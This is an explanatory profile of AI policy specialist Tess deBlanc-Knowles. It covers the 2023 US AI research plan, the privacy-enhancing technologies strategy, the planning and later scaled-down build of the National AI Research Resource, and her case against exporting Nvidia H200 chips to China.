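# Tess deBlanc-Knowles on US AI research, computing access and AI policy abroad

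## Who is Tess deBlanc-Knowles, and which federal AI strategies did she lead?

Tess deBlanc-Knowles is a US specialist in AI policy. In government she worked on how the country funds AI research, who gets the computing power for it, and how to study sensitive data without exposing the people in it. She served on the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and at the National Science Foundation (NSF). She now directs the technology programs of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. Two national strategies she helped run, one on AI research and one on privacy technology, came out in spring 2023. Both are committee documents, so her own opinions are found only in the articles she signed.

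### Career

Tess deBlanc-Knowles has a bachelor's degree in international and area studies from Washington University in St. Louis and a master's in security studies from Georgetown University, according to the Atlantic Council's profile *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*. Her earliest listed jobs were in defense, at the Pentagon office for countering weapons of mass destruction and at US Special Operations Command, according to *Tess DeBlanc-Knowles*, a January 2024 biography from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. She was also chief of staff at the Atlantic Council during her first period there. The biographies give no dates for these posts, so the order here assumes that they list her most recent jobs first.

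She then became director for research and analysis at NSCAI, a temporary commission that Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. The commission issued its final report in March 2021. After NSCAI, she moved to NSF, which funds much of the research at US universities. NSF lent her to OSTP, which advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across the government. IAPP's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*, a speaker biography from the main association of privacy professionals, calls this loan a "detail", the civil-service term.

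At OSTP she was senior policy advisor in the National AI Initiative Office, the central contact point for federal AI work. She co-chaired the task force that planned a National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for researchers without their own large computers. She also led OSTP's work on privacy technology. Her two-year assignment had ended by January 2024.

Back at NSF, she became special assistant to the director for AI. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had given federal agencies many tasks with deadlines, and AFCEA says she oversaw NSF's share. She also advised the agency's new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships and, according to the Atlantic Council, shaped NSF's AI investment strategy. In her current post, she oversees five programs, including the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, and writes commentary on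 chip exports, foreign partners and public trust.

### Who writes a national strategy

Both 2023 strategies came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across the executive branch. OSTP runs the council, and agency staff fill its committees, subcommittees and working groups. A strategy usually begins with a request from the White House or Congress. OSTP then publishes a request for information, the formal call for public comment. A writing team from several agencies drafts the text and other agencies ask for changes, so few sentences are one person's work. The council publishes the result under its own name.

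The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists deBlanc-Knowles as one of four co-chairs of the subcommittee on machine learning and AI. She is not listed among the 27 members of the writing team, who came from agencies including NASA, the Department of Agriculture and the Missile Defense Agency. Yet her AFCEA and Atlantic Council biographies both say she led the plan's development. They probably mean that she ran the process (timetable, disputes between agencies, final approval) and left the drafting to others.

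She is more closely tied to the privacy strategy than to the research plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics* (2023) lists her as one of the drafting committee's four co-chairs and one of eight people on the writing team. Another 21 officials sat on the committee. The privacy strategy is therefore fair evidence of what she was willing to put in writing with colleagues, while the research plan mainly reflects what Biden administration agencies could agree on.

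### The 2023 plan for AI research

The government issued its first national plan for AI research and development in 2016 and a second in 2019. These plans list research problems so that agencies can aim their grants at them and avoid duplicating each other. They carry no money, which only Congress can appropriate. The 2023 update has nine strategies:

1. Invest for the long term in fundamental and responsible AI research.
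2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together, including measures of how well such teams perform.
3. Study the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI, with work on fairness, privacy and explaining a system's outputs.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure, which takes better methods of testing them and of protecting them from attack.
5. Build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing, along with shared large-scale computing.
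6. Measure AI systems through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what the AI research workforce needs.
8. Expand partnerships between government, universities and companies.
9. Take a principled and coordinated approach to research with other countries.

The first eight strategies carry over from 2019, after agencies reviewed the old plan and judged its strategies still broadly valid, and the ninth is new. The text under the old headings changed more than the headings themselves. OSTP had asked for comments in February 2022 and received over 60, most of which dealt with ethics and social effects or with safety and security. The National Science and Technology Council therefore opened its summary by arguing that the country must manage AI's risks to benefit from it.

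The plan also covered generative AI. It appeared two months after GPT-4's release and cited GPT-4 among models whose skills "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". It called for research on why such models invent facts and repeat the biases of their training data, and on how to explain their outputs and protect the models against attack. It also acknowledged that the field had no unified theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, and called for work on which classes of problem they cannot solve even in principle. It left questions of regulation to other federal documents.

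The workforce strategy is modestly worded and is mostly an agenda for finding out what to do. It asks agencies to *understand* needs, and its first task is to describe and evaluate the existing AI workforce. Later tasks cover teaching material for all levels of education, support for university staff, retraining, AI expertise in more regions of the country and the recruitment of talented people from abroad. The strategy also calls for ethics to be taught as part of AI courses and for agencies to look at options for strengthening the government's own AI staff. It reaches well beyond researchers, since its stated aim is to prepare workers in every sector for AI.

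The ninth strategy covers research with other countries. Agencies should encourage a worldwide culture of trustworthy AI, support common systems and standards, make it easier for ideas and experts to cross borders, and direct joint projects at shared problems in areas such as environmental sustainability, healthcare and manufacturing. Two State Department officials were on the writing team. The strategy presents cooperation as both good in itself and a way to gain influence, because countries that do research together tend to end up writing technical standards together. DeBlanc-Knowles wrote about foreign partnerships again at the Atlantic Council, in essays that are more about selling technology than sharing research.

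### What came after it

The Trump administration began replacing the plan less than two years after its release. An executive order of January 2025 called for a new AI Action Plan, and in April the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence...* (2025) invited the public to explain how the 2023 document "can be rewritten" to secure American dominance in AI. The notice emphasized research that companies are unlikely to fund because the returns are distant or uncertain.

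Much of the 2023 plan survives in the notice's list of possible priorities, including fundamental research, human-AI interaction, security and reliability, standards, infrastructure for researchers and education for workers. The notice mentions research partnerships with industry just before the list. Two of the plan's nine strategies have no counterpart, although the notice allows that other areas could matter. These are the third, on ethics and social effects, and the ninth, on work with other countries, which was the only strategy the 2023 plan had added. There was some continuity in staff, as the contact for questions, Faisal D'Souza, had been a member of the 2023 writing team.

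The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, observed in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence...* (2025) that the plan had reflected the administration's priorities under Obama, Trump and Biden alike.

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* repeated the call for a new research plan, with OSTP in the lead. OSTP seems not to have published the new plan by late summer 2026. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research and collected the comments, still describes it in the future tense on its website. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, an audit dated August 27, 2026, counted seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as complete and 54 as partly implemented. Its account of the research recommendations covers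 laboratories, computing access and model evaluation, but does not mention a new research plan.

OSTP published a different document that month, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which fulfils a separate legal duty and covers research for military capability and homeland defense. AI and autonomy is one of its 15 critical technology areas, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Stan added that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, very likely the one that would replace the 2023 update.

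### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) are methods for learning from sensitive data without seeing the data themselves. They could help a hospital train a cancer-detection system when it has too few patient records of its own and privacy law rightly makes it hard to get other hospitals' records. OSTP set up an interagency committee on PETs in January 2022. That June, two OSTP officials, deBlanc-Knowles and principal deputy US chief technology officer Alexander Macgillivray, made the public case for PETs in an article on the White House website.

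Macgillivray and deBlanc-Knowles described researchers finding early signs of cancer across a wide range of medical records, states exchanging public health data, and cities managing traffic without tracking drivers. They thought privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) could change how society protects privacy. They said few organizations used PETs because the methods needed more research, cost money, required scarce expertise and rarely carried over from one problem to the next.

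Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a disease, but none will reveal its own count. Hospital A has 120 cases, B has 75 and C has 210. Each hospital splits its count into three "shares". It draws two at random from 0 to 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count once the thousands are dropped (arithmetic modulo 1,000). A's shares might be 417, 886 and 817, which sum to 2,120 and leave 120. Each hospital keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

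| | True count (secret) | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hospital A | 120 | 417 | 886 | 817 |
| From hospital B | 75 | 903 | 254 | 918 |
| From hospital C | 210 | 338 | 561 | 311 |
| Sum, thousands dropped | | 658 | 701 | 46 |

Each hospital now adds the three shares it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums, 658, 701 and 46, add up to 1,405. Dropping the thousand leaves 405, the true total. A received only the number 903 from B, and B was equally likely to send that number whether it had 5 cases or 500. A knows the total and its own count, so it can work out that B and C have 285 cases between them, but not how many each has.

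This is a simple form of secure multiparty computation, which organizations already use. The Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to measure the gender pay gap across the city's employers without any of them disclosing a salary. In 2016, 69 employers contributed data on 113,000 employees. By 2021, there were 134 employers and 156,000 employees, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

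### The "false veneer of privacy"

Without hospital C, A and B can run the same procedure, and every number they exchange will still be random. But when the total appears, A can subtract its own count to get B's, so the counts aren't private even though the cryptography worked correctly.

Macgillivray and deBlanc-Knowles were referring to this kind of failure when they warned that PETs could provide "a false veneer of privacy", leading people to think a data-sharing arrangement is safer than it is. They also worried that PETs don't correct flaws in the underlying data, so an analysis that discriminates because its data are biased will still discriminate when a PET is used. The passage is unusually frank for an article meant to promote a government initiative. In the accompanying call for comments, *Request for Information on Advancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2022), the Office of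 Science and Technology Policy also asked about the risk that users would misunderstand what the methods guarantee.

One answer was that the government's existing privacy protections were superficial. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022), a Washington research and advocacy group, argued that the traditional practice of removing names and addresses from a dataset does not work, because anyone can match the remaining data against other databases. It cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that date of birth, gender and ZIP code uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. The Census Bureau's own tests showed that an attacker could use the published results of the 2010 census to infer the sex, age, race and ethnicity of 142 million people, and could identify 52 million by name by adding commercial data.

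EPIC wanted the national strategy to prioritize one alternative, differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that the output hardly depends on whether any particular person is in the data. Under the standard definition, if two datasets differ by one person, the probability of any given result may differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who studies the result learns almost nothing about any individual. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which makes the statistics less accurate. EPIC also asked that agencies move more research money into PETs generally.

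The committee that deBlanc-Knowles co-chaired received 77 written comments and heard from nearly 300 people at three public roundtables. Its strategy came out on March 30, 2023, during that year's Summit for Democracy, as MeriTalk reported in *OSTP Unveils Strategy to Advance Data Privacy Tech*. The committee largely agreed with EPIC about the weakness of older methods. It warned that outsiders with extra information can defeat k-anonymity, a technique that blurs details until each person in a table looks the same as at least k − 1 others. It cited the Census Bureau's switch to differential privacy for the 2020 census as a model.

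But the strategy lists differential privacy as one of eight main techniques, each with drawbacks, and doesn't choose a best one. The committee wrote that no one had found a general way to choose ε, and that the method suited only simpler kinds of data, such as tables. The noise can also reduce accuracy most for the smallest groups, who are often the people privacy rules are meant to protect. These are good reasons not to favor one technique. EPIC compared differential privacy with deleting names, which is easy to improve on, while the committee had to consider hospitals pooling brain scans and banks looking for fraud, where noisy tables are of little help.

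The committee discussed the veneer problem at greater length. It repeated the warning, this time calling it a "false sense of privacy", and added that PETs can be harder to audit than ordinary systems because they also hide information from the auditor, so an organization might never notice a leak. It also noted that the result of even a secure calculation can reveal information about individuals, as happened with the two hospitals. Its proposed remedies included technical standards, testbeds where users could try a method before relying on it, plans for responding to leaks, and guidance from regulators on whether a given PET satisfies existing privacy law, which was then uncertain. A steering group with members from government, industry and civil society would oversee certification.

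The strategy makes 16 recommendations but regulates no one, and its verbs are mostly "should" and "could". A company that sells a weak product as privacy-preserving faces no new penalty under it. Nextgov's *White House Launches Strategy to Advance Data Privacy Tech and Processes* went too far in presenting the strategy as a new chapter in regulating data privacy.

Part of the research agenda gained some force seven months later, when Biden's executive order of October 2023 instructed the director of NSF to fund a research network to develop PETs and expand their use. DeBlanc-Knowles, by then back at NSF, oversaw the agency's work under the order. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

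## What was the National AI Research Resource meant to do, and what became of it?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal program that gives US researchers and students computing power, data and training for AI work. The task force that deBlanc-Knowles co-chaired planned it in 2023 as a $2.6 billion facility. NSF has built a much smaller version, which began as a pilot and has been a lasting program with its own operations center since September 2026.

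### The cost of taking part

Frontier AI research takes large amounts of compute, or processing power, mostly from specialized chips. The NAIRR Task Force, in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cited estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. By those estimates, a model about 14 times larger cost 32 times as much to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

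Even top research universities struggle with these bills, and smaller institutions are also short of AI expertise, according to Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI*. Stanford University found that companies produced over 90 percent of the notable models it tracked for 2025, according to Larry Klosowski's *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026). The Task Force also described a "brain drain" of leading researchers from universities to a few rich companies.

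NSCAI had treated the shortage as a matter of national security. Its 2021 final report proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That was nearly four times NSF's 2021 budget, and Congress never approved close to that much. The commission also wanted three times as many national AI research institutes, a new agency called the National Technology Foundation, and the NAIRR itself. For talent, it proposed an academy to train technologists for government, a civilian reserve of part-time digital experts and easier immigration for highly skilled people. The proposals came from 15 commissioners led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. DeBlanc-Knowles was on their staff, but that doesn't show that any particular proposal was hers.

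### The Task Force

The commissioners recommended the NAIRR in 2020, and Congress took it up before the commission had finished its work. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, told NSF to set up a task force in consultation with OSTP. The task force was to judge whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable and to propose a roadmap, but it had no power to build anything.

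The Task Force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Dan Stanzione, who ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Lynne Parker was the co-chair from OSTP until August 2022, when deBlanc-Knowles took over. The co-chair from NSF was Erwin Gianchandani until October 2021 and Manish Parashar after that.

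DeBlanc-Knowles became co-chair after the NAIRR Task Force had published its interim report in May 2022. That report already contained the four goals and the idea of an independent operator linking many suppliers through one website. She was co-chair for three of the 11 public meetings, including the January 2023 meeting where members voted on the final text. The remaining questions were mostly practical: a budget, a timetable, a division of work between agencies and a draft law. The final report does not attribute any view to her personally.

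### The plan of January 2023

The Task Force gave the NAIRR four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It suggested ways to measure each, such as the number of startups that users founded or the share of AI researchers from underrepresented groups.

The facility would link computers at universities, national laboratories and commercial cloud companies, and users would reach them all through a single portal. The portal would also offer datasets, software, training and testbeds (controlled environments for trying out AI systems). At least one machine had to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

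NSF would be the administrative home, which a majority of the Task Force supported. A small NSF office would pay and supervise an organization outside government, which would run the service day to day. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction and approve the suppliers. The Task Force involved several agencies because it thought a single agency would neglect researchers outside its own mission, though giving everything to one agency would have been simpler. But this arrangement meant most of the money would have to pass through several agencies' budgets, so Congress could leave gaps in the facility by funding some agencies and not others.

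Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could use the NAIRR if they belonged to a college, a nonprofit, a government body or a small business with a federal research grant. Researchers at other companies would get limited access for work in the public interest.

To protect privacy, the Task Force divided the facility into an open zone and a secure one. The secure zone would follow the "Five Safes", a framework for sensitive data: officials approve the project, users complete training and sign agreements, the work happens in a controlled setting, the data are protected against re-identification, and someone checks the results before they leave the zone. The Task Force expected the open zone to start first because the legal questions around sensitive data would take longer.

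It proposed protecting civil rights with an ethics board, yearly training for every user and a way to quarantine datasets with legal or discriminatory problems. Researchers could study retired datasets in an archive to learn how such biases arise. The ethics board would only advise, while the operator would write the rules and the steering committee would review them.

Of the $2.6 billion, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources over six years. Another $370 million would cover running the service, and $30 million would pay outside evaluators. Agencies would spend $750 million on new resources every two years and retire each resource after six, so that the resources would not all become obsolete at once. Choosing an operator would take a year, the first users would arrive within 21 months of the launch, and the facility would reach its full size by the fourth year.

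### One researcher's route in

Suppose a biologist at a small Iowa college wants to train a model to recognize crop disease in drone photographs, but the college has no suitable computer. Under the 2023 plan, she could first browse the public catalog of datasets and teaching materials without an account.

To run anything, she would sign up, complete the training on privacy and civil rights, and fill in a short form for a startup allocation. The allocation would give her about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a one-semester class or a first test of her idea. Staff would answer within two weeks.

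If the test went well, she would write a fuller proposal estimating how much computing she needed. Expert panels would meet every three months to judge these requests. They could approve hers, reduce it, refuse it or direct her to a different machine. If she already had a federal research grant, she might skip this step, because agencies could attach computing credits to their grants.

She would then choose between, say, a university supercomputer and a commercial cloud, load a standard set of AI software and start training. Each hour would use credits, and she could ask for more if she ran out, because AI workloads are hard to predict. A public register would list her project, and she would normally have to share her code and results. If she later wanted confidential farm records, she would need separate approval to work in the secure zone.

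The procedure suits someone at a small college fairly well. The first step requires little, and panels review only larger requests. The full proposal is probably the harder part, since it favors people who have written proposals before. The Task Force told the operator to pay particular attention to underserved communities, but left the operator to decide how.

### Would wider access change the research?

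The Task Force's main argument for the spending was that access to compute affects who does AI research, which in turn affects what they study. In the White House announcement of the report, OSTP director Arati Prabhakar said the country would realize AI's potential only when "many more kinds of researchers" had powerful tools.

The first half of the argument is weaker. The Task Force pointed out that Hispanic students earned 7 percent of the AI doctorates that went to US residents in 2020, and Black students 2 percent, although these groups make up 18.9 and 13.6 percent of the population. These figures don't show that a shortage of compute caused the gap. The Task Force also reported that women earned about 20 percent of AI doctorates and about the same share of computer science doctorates overall. Much of computer science needs far less computing than AI does, so if expensive machines were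 keeping women out, their share should have been lower in AI. The obstacle probably comes earlier, in school or college, where the NAIRR's classroom allocations might help more than its supercomputers.

Wider access is more likely to change which *institutions* take part, because a college with no machine cannot run the experiment at all.

It might also change which subjects researchers study. The pilot's early teams worked on agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Klosowski argues that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can check whether a model works outside the place where it was developed. A company selling the model has less reason to check.

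Critics replied that free compute could narrow research instead. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which both study technology's effects on society, argued that industry money had already pushed academic computer science toward questions that need huge datasets and machines. They said a shared supercomputer would push it further and do little for the lawyers, historians and anthropologists who study AI's harms. A computing credit is indeed no use to a historian, but that is a reason to fund historians as well. It is an argument against the NAIRR only if the two compete for the same money.

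The Task Force wanted outside evaluators to compare results with what would have happened without the NAIRR. NSF's published totals for the pilot count projects and users, but they don't separate researchers who had no alternative from those who would have found computing time elsewhere, so they can't show how much difference the pilot made.

### Would the money go to the cloud companies?

The two organizations' main objection was that the program would strengthen the large technology companies whose hold on AI it was meant to loosen. They argued that only those companies could supply computing on this scale, so the program would end up paying them for it. The companies also provide the software environments in which researchers work, so researchers would depend on them for more than rented computing.

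The two organizations supported their argument with statements from the NAIRR's own advocates. NSCAI had favored partnerships with companies because these avoided the upfront costs of a government data center. John Etchemendy of Stanford, another supporter, had told *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake", since it would be out of date within a few years. The organizations wanted the Task Force to drop shared infrastructure altogether and recommend scholarships and research on AI's social effects.

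The Task Force responded mainly through the resource's design. In its interim report, it recommended a mix of public and commercial machines, endorsed no vendor and called for regular competitions between suppliers. The final plan required at least 18 suppliers once the resource reached full size and capped each award at $200 million.

These rules would stop one company from dominating, but cloud companies as a group could still win most of the money, because the Task Force left the balance between public and commercial machines to the competitions. The Task Force also had a good practical reason to include commercial clouds. The National Institutes of Health, for example, had put over 36 petabytes of genetic data on two of them, and moving that much data to another machine is slow. This was also a sign of how much public research already depended on these companies.

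Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still skeptical when she spoke to Marketplace after the pilot began (*Who benefits from a national AI program?*, 2024). So far, the feared transfer of public money has not happened, largely because Congress never provided the $2.25 billion. In the pilot, companies gave resources to the program, with Nvidia pledging $30 million in computing and support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The worry about dependence is better supported, because students who learn on donated credits learn the donor's tools, and the donor can stop giving.

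### What NSF built

The Task Force had attached a draft bill to its plan. Members of both parties introduced a similar one, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. It failed to pass before that Congress ended, and supporters introduced it again in 2025.

The NAIRR began instead as a pilot. The Task Force had suggested running one temporarily on existing machines while the government built the full facility, and in an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told NSF to launch it. NSF opened the pilot in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 19 industry organizations, according to GovCIO Media's *How NSF is Expanding Access to Research to Advance AI Innovation*. That page introduces a podcast interview with deBlanc-Knowles from the following month. She discussed the partnerships behind the pilot, wider access to AI research, and how leadership in AI could create opportunities for government,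 industry and universities. These subjects fit the Task Force's case, in which companies are partners in widening access, but they are weak evidence of her own views on talent.

The pilot survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's order. By autumn 2025 it had supported over 400 research teams, with 14 agencies and 28 private partners. Government Executive (2026) reported that it was due to expire in January 2026. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to continue it, and NSF invited bids for an operations center in September 2025.

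The San Diego Supercomputer Center won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). Both centers belong to public universities, which may somewhat reassure people who feared a corporate takeover. Both universities had a member on the Task Force, Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Stanzione of Texas, but the award came through an open call three and a half years after the plan. The center will run the portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. Its award does not pay for research or buying machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call.

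Other NSF programs will supply part of what is missing. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional hubs to widen access to compute, and it has awarded $83 million for shared research data systems. The new center will coordinate with both.

| | Planned in January 2023 | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | About $60 million a year | About $7 million a year |
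| Computers, data and other resources | $375 million a year | Existing public machines, company contributions, and the separate hub and data programs |
| Users | 50,000 at opening, 150,000 at full size | Over 800 research projects since 2024, and "thousands" of innovators and students |
| Status | Full size by the fourth year | Pilot handing over to the operations center |

The number of projects roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, so researchers want the service. But its purpose has changed along with its budget. When NSF announced the center, it cited scientific discovery, national capacity and American leadership. It did not mention diversity of talent or trustworthy AI, which were two of the Task Force's four goals.

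Even the full plan would have been small next to a leading company's computing resources. The Task Force wanted 140 to 180 million hours a year on computers with four AI chips each, to be shared among 150,000 people. That is equivalent to 64,000 to 82,000 chips running day and night. In January 2024, the month the pilot opened, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, over four times as many.

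The Task Force used GPT-3 as its benchmark for scale. At full size, the NAIRR could have let up to 120 teams a year work on problems of that scale while serving 75,000 other users. GPT-3 was already over two years old when the plan came out. Academics could have used such a facility to examine AI systems, adapt them and apply them to science, but not to build rivals to the companies' best models. NSF has since built something even smaller, though the biologist in Iowa would probably notice the difference less than a team hoping to train a large model from scratch.

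## What does deBlanc-Knowles argue about AI chips, exports and foreign partners?

DeBlanc-Knowles opposes selling advanced AI chips to China but wants the United States to export more of its technology to countries where China is competing for influence. She argued against chip sales in an essay in December 2025, when President Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China. Far fewer H200s reached China in 2026 than US rules allowed, mostly because Beijing kept them out.

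### The H200 decision

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell there. In April of that year, Trump's administration had announced a ban on sales of a weaker chip, the H20, but in July he allowed them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. China's internet regulator then banned Chinese companies from buying the H20.

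DeBlanc-Knowles responded that week in the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, first setting out the administration's reasons for the sales. Nvidia would gain access to the world's largest single market, and the next generation of Chinese AI would probably run on US hardware. Supporters also expected the sales to take revenue from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which could slow China's effort to stop relying on Western technology. Taxpayers would get a share of the money. Holding back Blackwell was a compromise with people who feared for the US lead in AI.

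She doubted that the government had a clear legal way to charge its fee. It found one in January, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, so the administration required them to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way to China and charged a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country.

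### Her case against the sales

DeBlanc-Knowles argues that the United States is ahead of China in only one ingredient of AI, aggregate computing power, which is the total that a country's companies and institutions hold. She puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at 74 percent in mid-2025 and China's at 14 percent. Chinese companies build models that rival the best US ones. China also trains top researchers, has as much data as the United States and more from its surveillance system, and generated over twice as much electricity in 2024.

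If Chinese companies already match the best US models with a fifth of the computing power, more of it can't be as decisive as deBlanc-Knowles suggests. But she may overstate how close they are. Chris McGuire, who also opposed the sales, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations collection *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that H200s could help Chinese developers close the gap with US labs, which implies that a gap remains. Companies also need computing power for more than training their best model. DeBlanc-Knowles mentions experimenting with new designs and serving users, and a company with a good model still needs enough machines to serve a hundred million customers.

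She then argues that China could make up for the H200's age by buying a lot of them. Developers can split a training run among thousands of chips, each of which does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others. Slower chips can produce the same result, but it costs more because developers need more chips, networking and electricity. Huawei already links 384 of its own chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwells, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. ITIF, which supported the sales, offered this as proof that Nvidia faces real competition, but the example also supports deBlanc-Knowles's point. If Huawei can do this with worse chips, Chinese companies could do it with H200s, and they have the electricity.

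She expected Chinese companies to use the H200s to train new models and to sell cloud computing abroad in competition with US providers. That would work against Trump's own goal of making the US AI stack, from chips to applications, the world's standard. China's chipmakers could not yet supply enough chips for this training and cloud computing. The administration estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, or 1 to 2 percent of US production. H200s would fill the gap until Chinese chips caught up, and then Chinese companies "would almost certainly move away from Nvidia".

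DeBlanc-Knowles also thought that limiting sales to approved companies would probably not keep the chips from the Chinese military, because China's policy of "civil-military fusion" ties private industry to the armed forces. There is good evidence for this. CNAS cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. An approved buyer could also let the military use its chips over the internet. But a ban might not do much better, since a military program needs far fewer chips than a cloud company and may be able to get them from smugglers. On the morning of Trump's announcement, US prosecutors in Houston said they had disrupted a scheme to smuggle H200s and older H100s.

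Finally, she worried that Nvidia could not supply China without making US customers wait, including the research universities that the NAIRR was supposed to help. The January rule requires exporters to certify that this won't happen. CNAS doubted that any exporter could honestly certify this, because the H200 and Blackwell depend on the same production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, whose chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

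### How much computing power was at stake?

The Commerce Department's January rule capped exports of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to US customers, which would let China buy 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip, China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. They expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of only 390,000 in 2026, though they called that estimate very uncertain. If China had bought everything the rule allowed, imports and domestic production together would have added about 1.28 million, over three times as much as domestic production alone.

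McGuire considered a larger sale of three million H200s in a year, roughly in line with China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. That sale would "at least triple" the computing power China could add, or multiply it almost ninefold based on CNAS's lower figure for Chinese production.

These numbers support deBlanc-Knowles's claim that the sales could matter a great deal to China, but they give less support to her claim that the sales would "significantly degrade" the US advantage. US computing power has been growing about threefold a year, and CNAS points out that at that rate the US lead would keep widening if exports stayed fixed. Suppose the US total is 74 units and China's is 14. If the US total triples to 222, China needs 42 to keep the same ratio.

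But the sales could hurt US interests even if China still had less computing power in total. The 890,000 chips would have provided nearly as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which CNAS judged was enough to train models as good as the best US ones, or better. They would also give Chinese cloud companies computing power to sell abroad, which was deBlanc-Knowles's more specific fear.

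### Does China have 14 percent or a quarter?

ITIF puts China's share of the world's computing power much higher, at about one-quarter, compared with 44 percent for the United States. It concludes that China can compete without H200 chips.

The two sets of figures measure different things. DeBlanc-Knowles's almost certainly come from a report on AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI. According to CNAS, that report gave the United States 74.4 percent in early 2025 and the rest of the world outside China 11.5 percent, which leaves 14.1 percent for China. ITIF describes capacity "across its data centers" without defining capacity, but a count of data centers in general would include those that run websites, payments and video on ordinary processors. DeBlanc-Knowles's figures are the better guide to who can train and run advanced AI, although they were already getting old when she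 used them.

ITIF also said that China had a surplus of computing power after a boom in data center construction. Chinese prices in 2026 suggest that it didn't have a surplus of machines as good as those with Nvidia's H200 chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for over 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing's import limits helped push up the price, but companies would not have paid it if they had plenty of equally good machines sitting idle.

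### Would a ban backfire?

The more serious objection is that export controls help the Chinese chip industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) made this argument about Nvidia's H20 chip four months before deBlanc-Knowles's essay. A shortage of US chips gives Huawei more customers and China more reason to invest in the company. Huawei's phones and other devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so if its chips become nearly as good as Nvidia's, buyers there may choose Huawei for everything.

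ITIF also argued that selling H200s keeps Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia's software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, while Huawei's chips use a different one called CANN. Switching is slow and expensive, so developers who are forced to leave CUDA may never return.

DeBlanc-Knowles responds that China will leave Nvidia as soon as it can, whatever Washington does. Events in 2026 mostly support her. The United States allowed the sales, but Beijing kept restricting imports to protect its own industry. Nvidia can't make Chinese companies dependent on its chips if their government won't let them buy any. ITIF had noted that Beijing preferred domestic chips even when they were worse, but it still hoped that trade negotiators could open the market.

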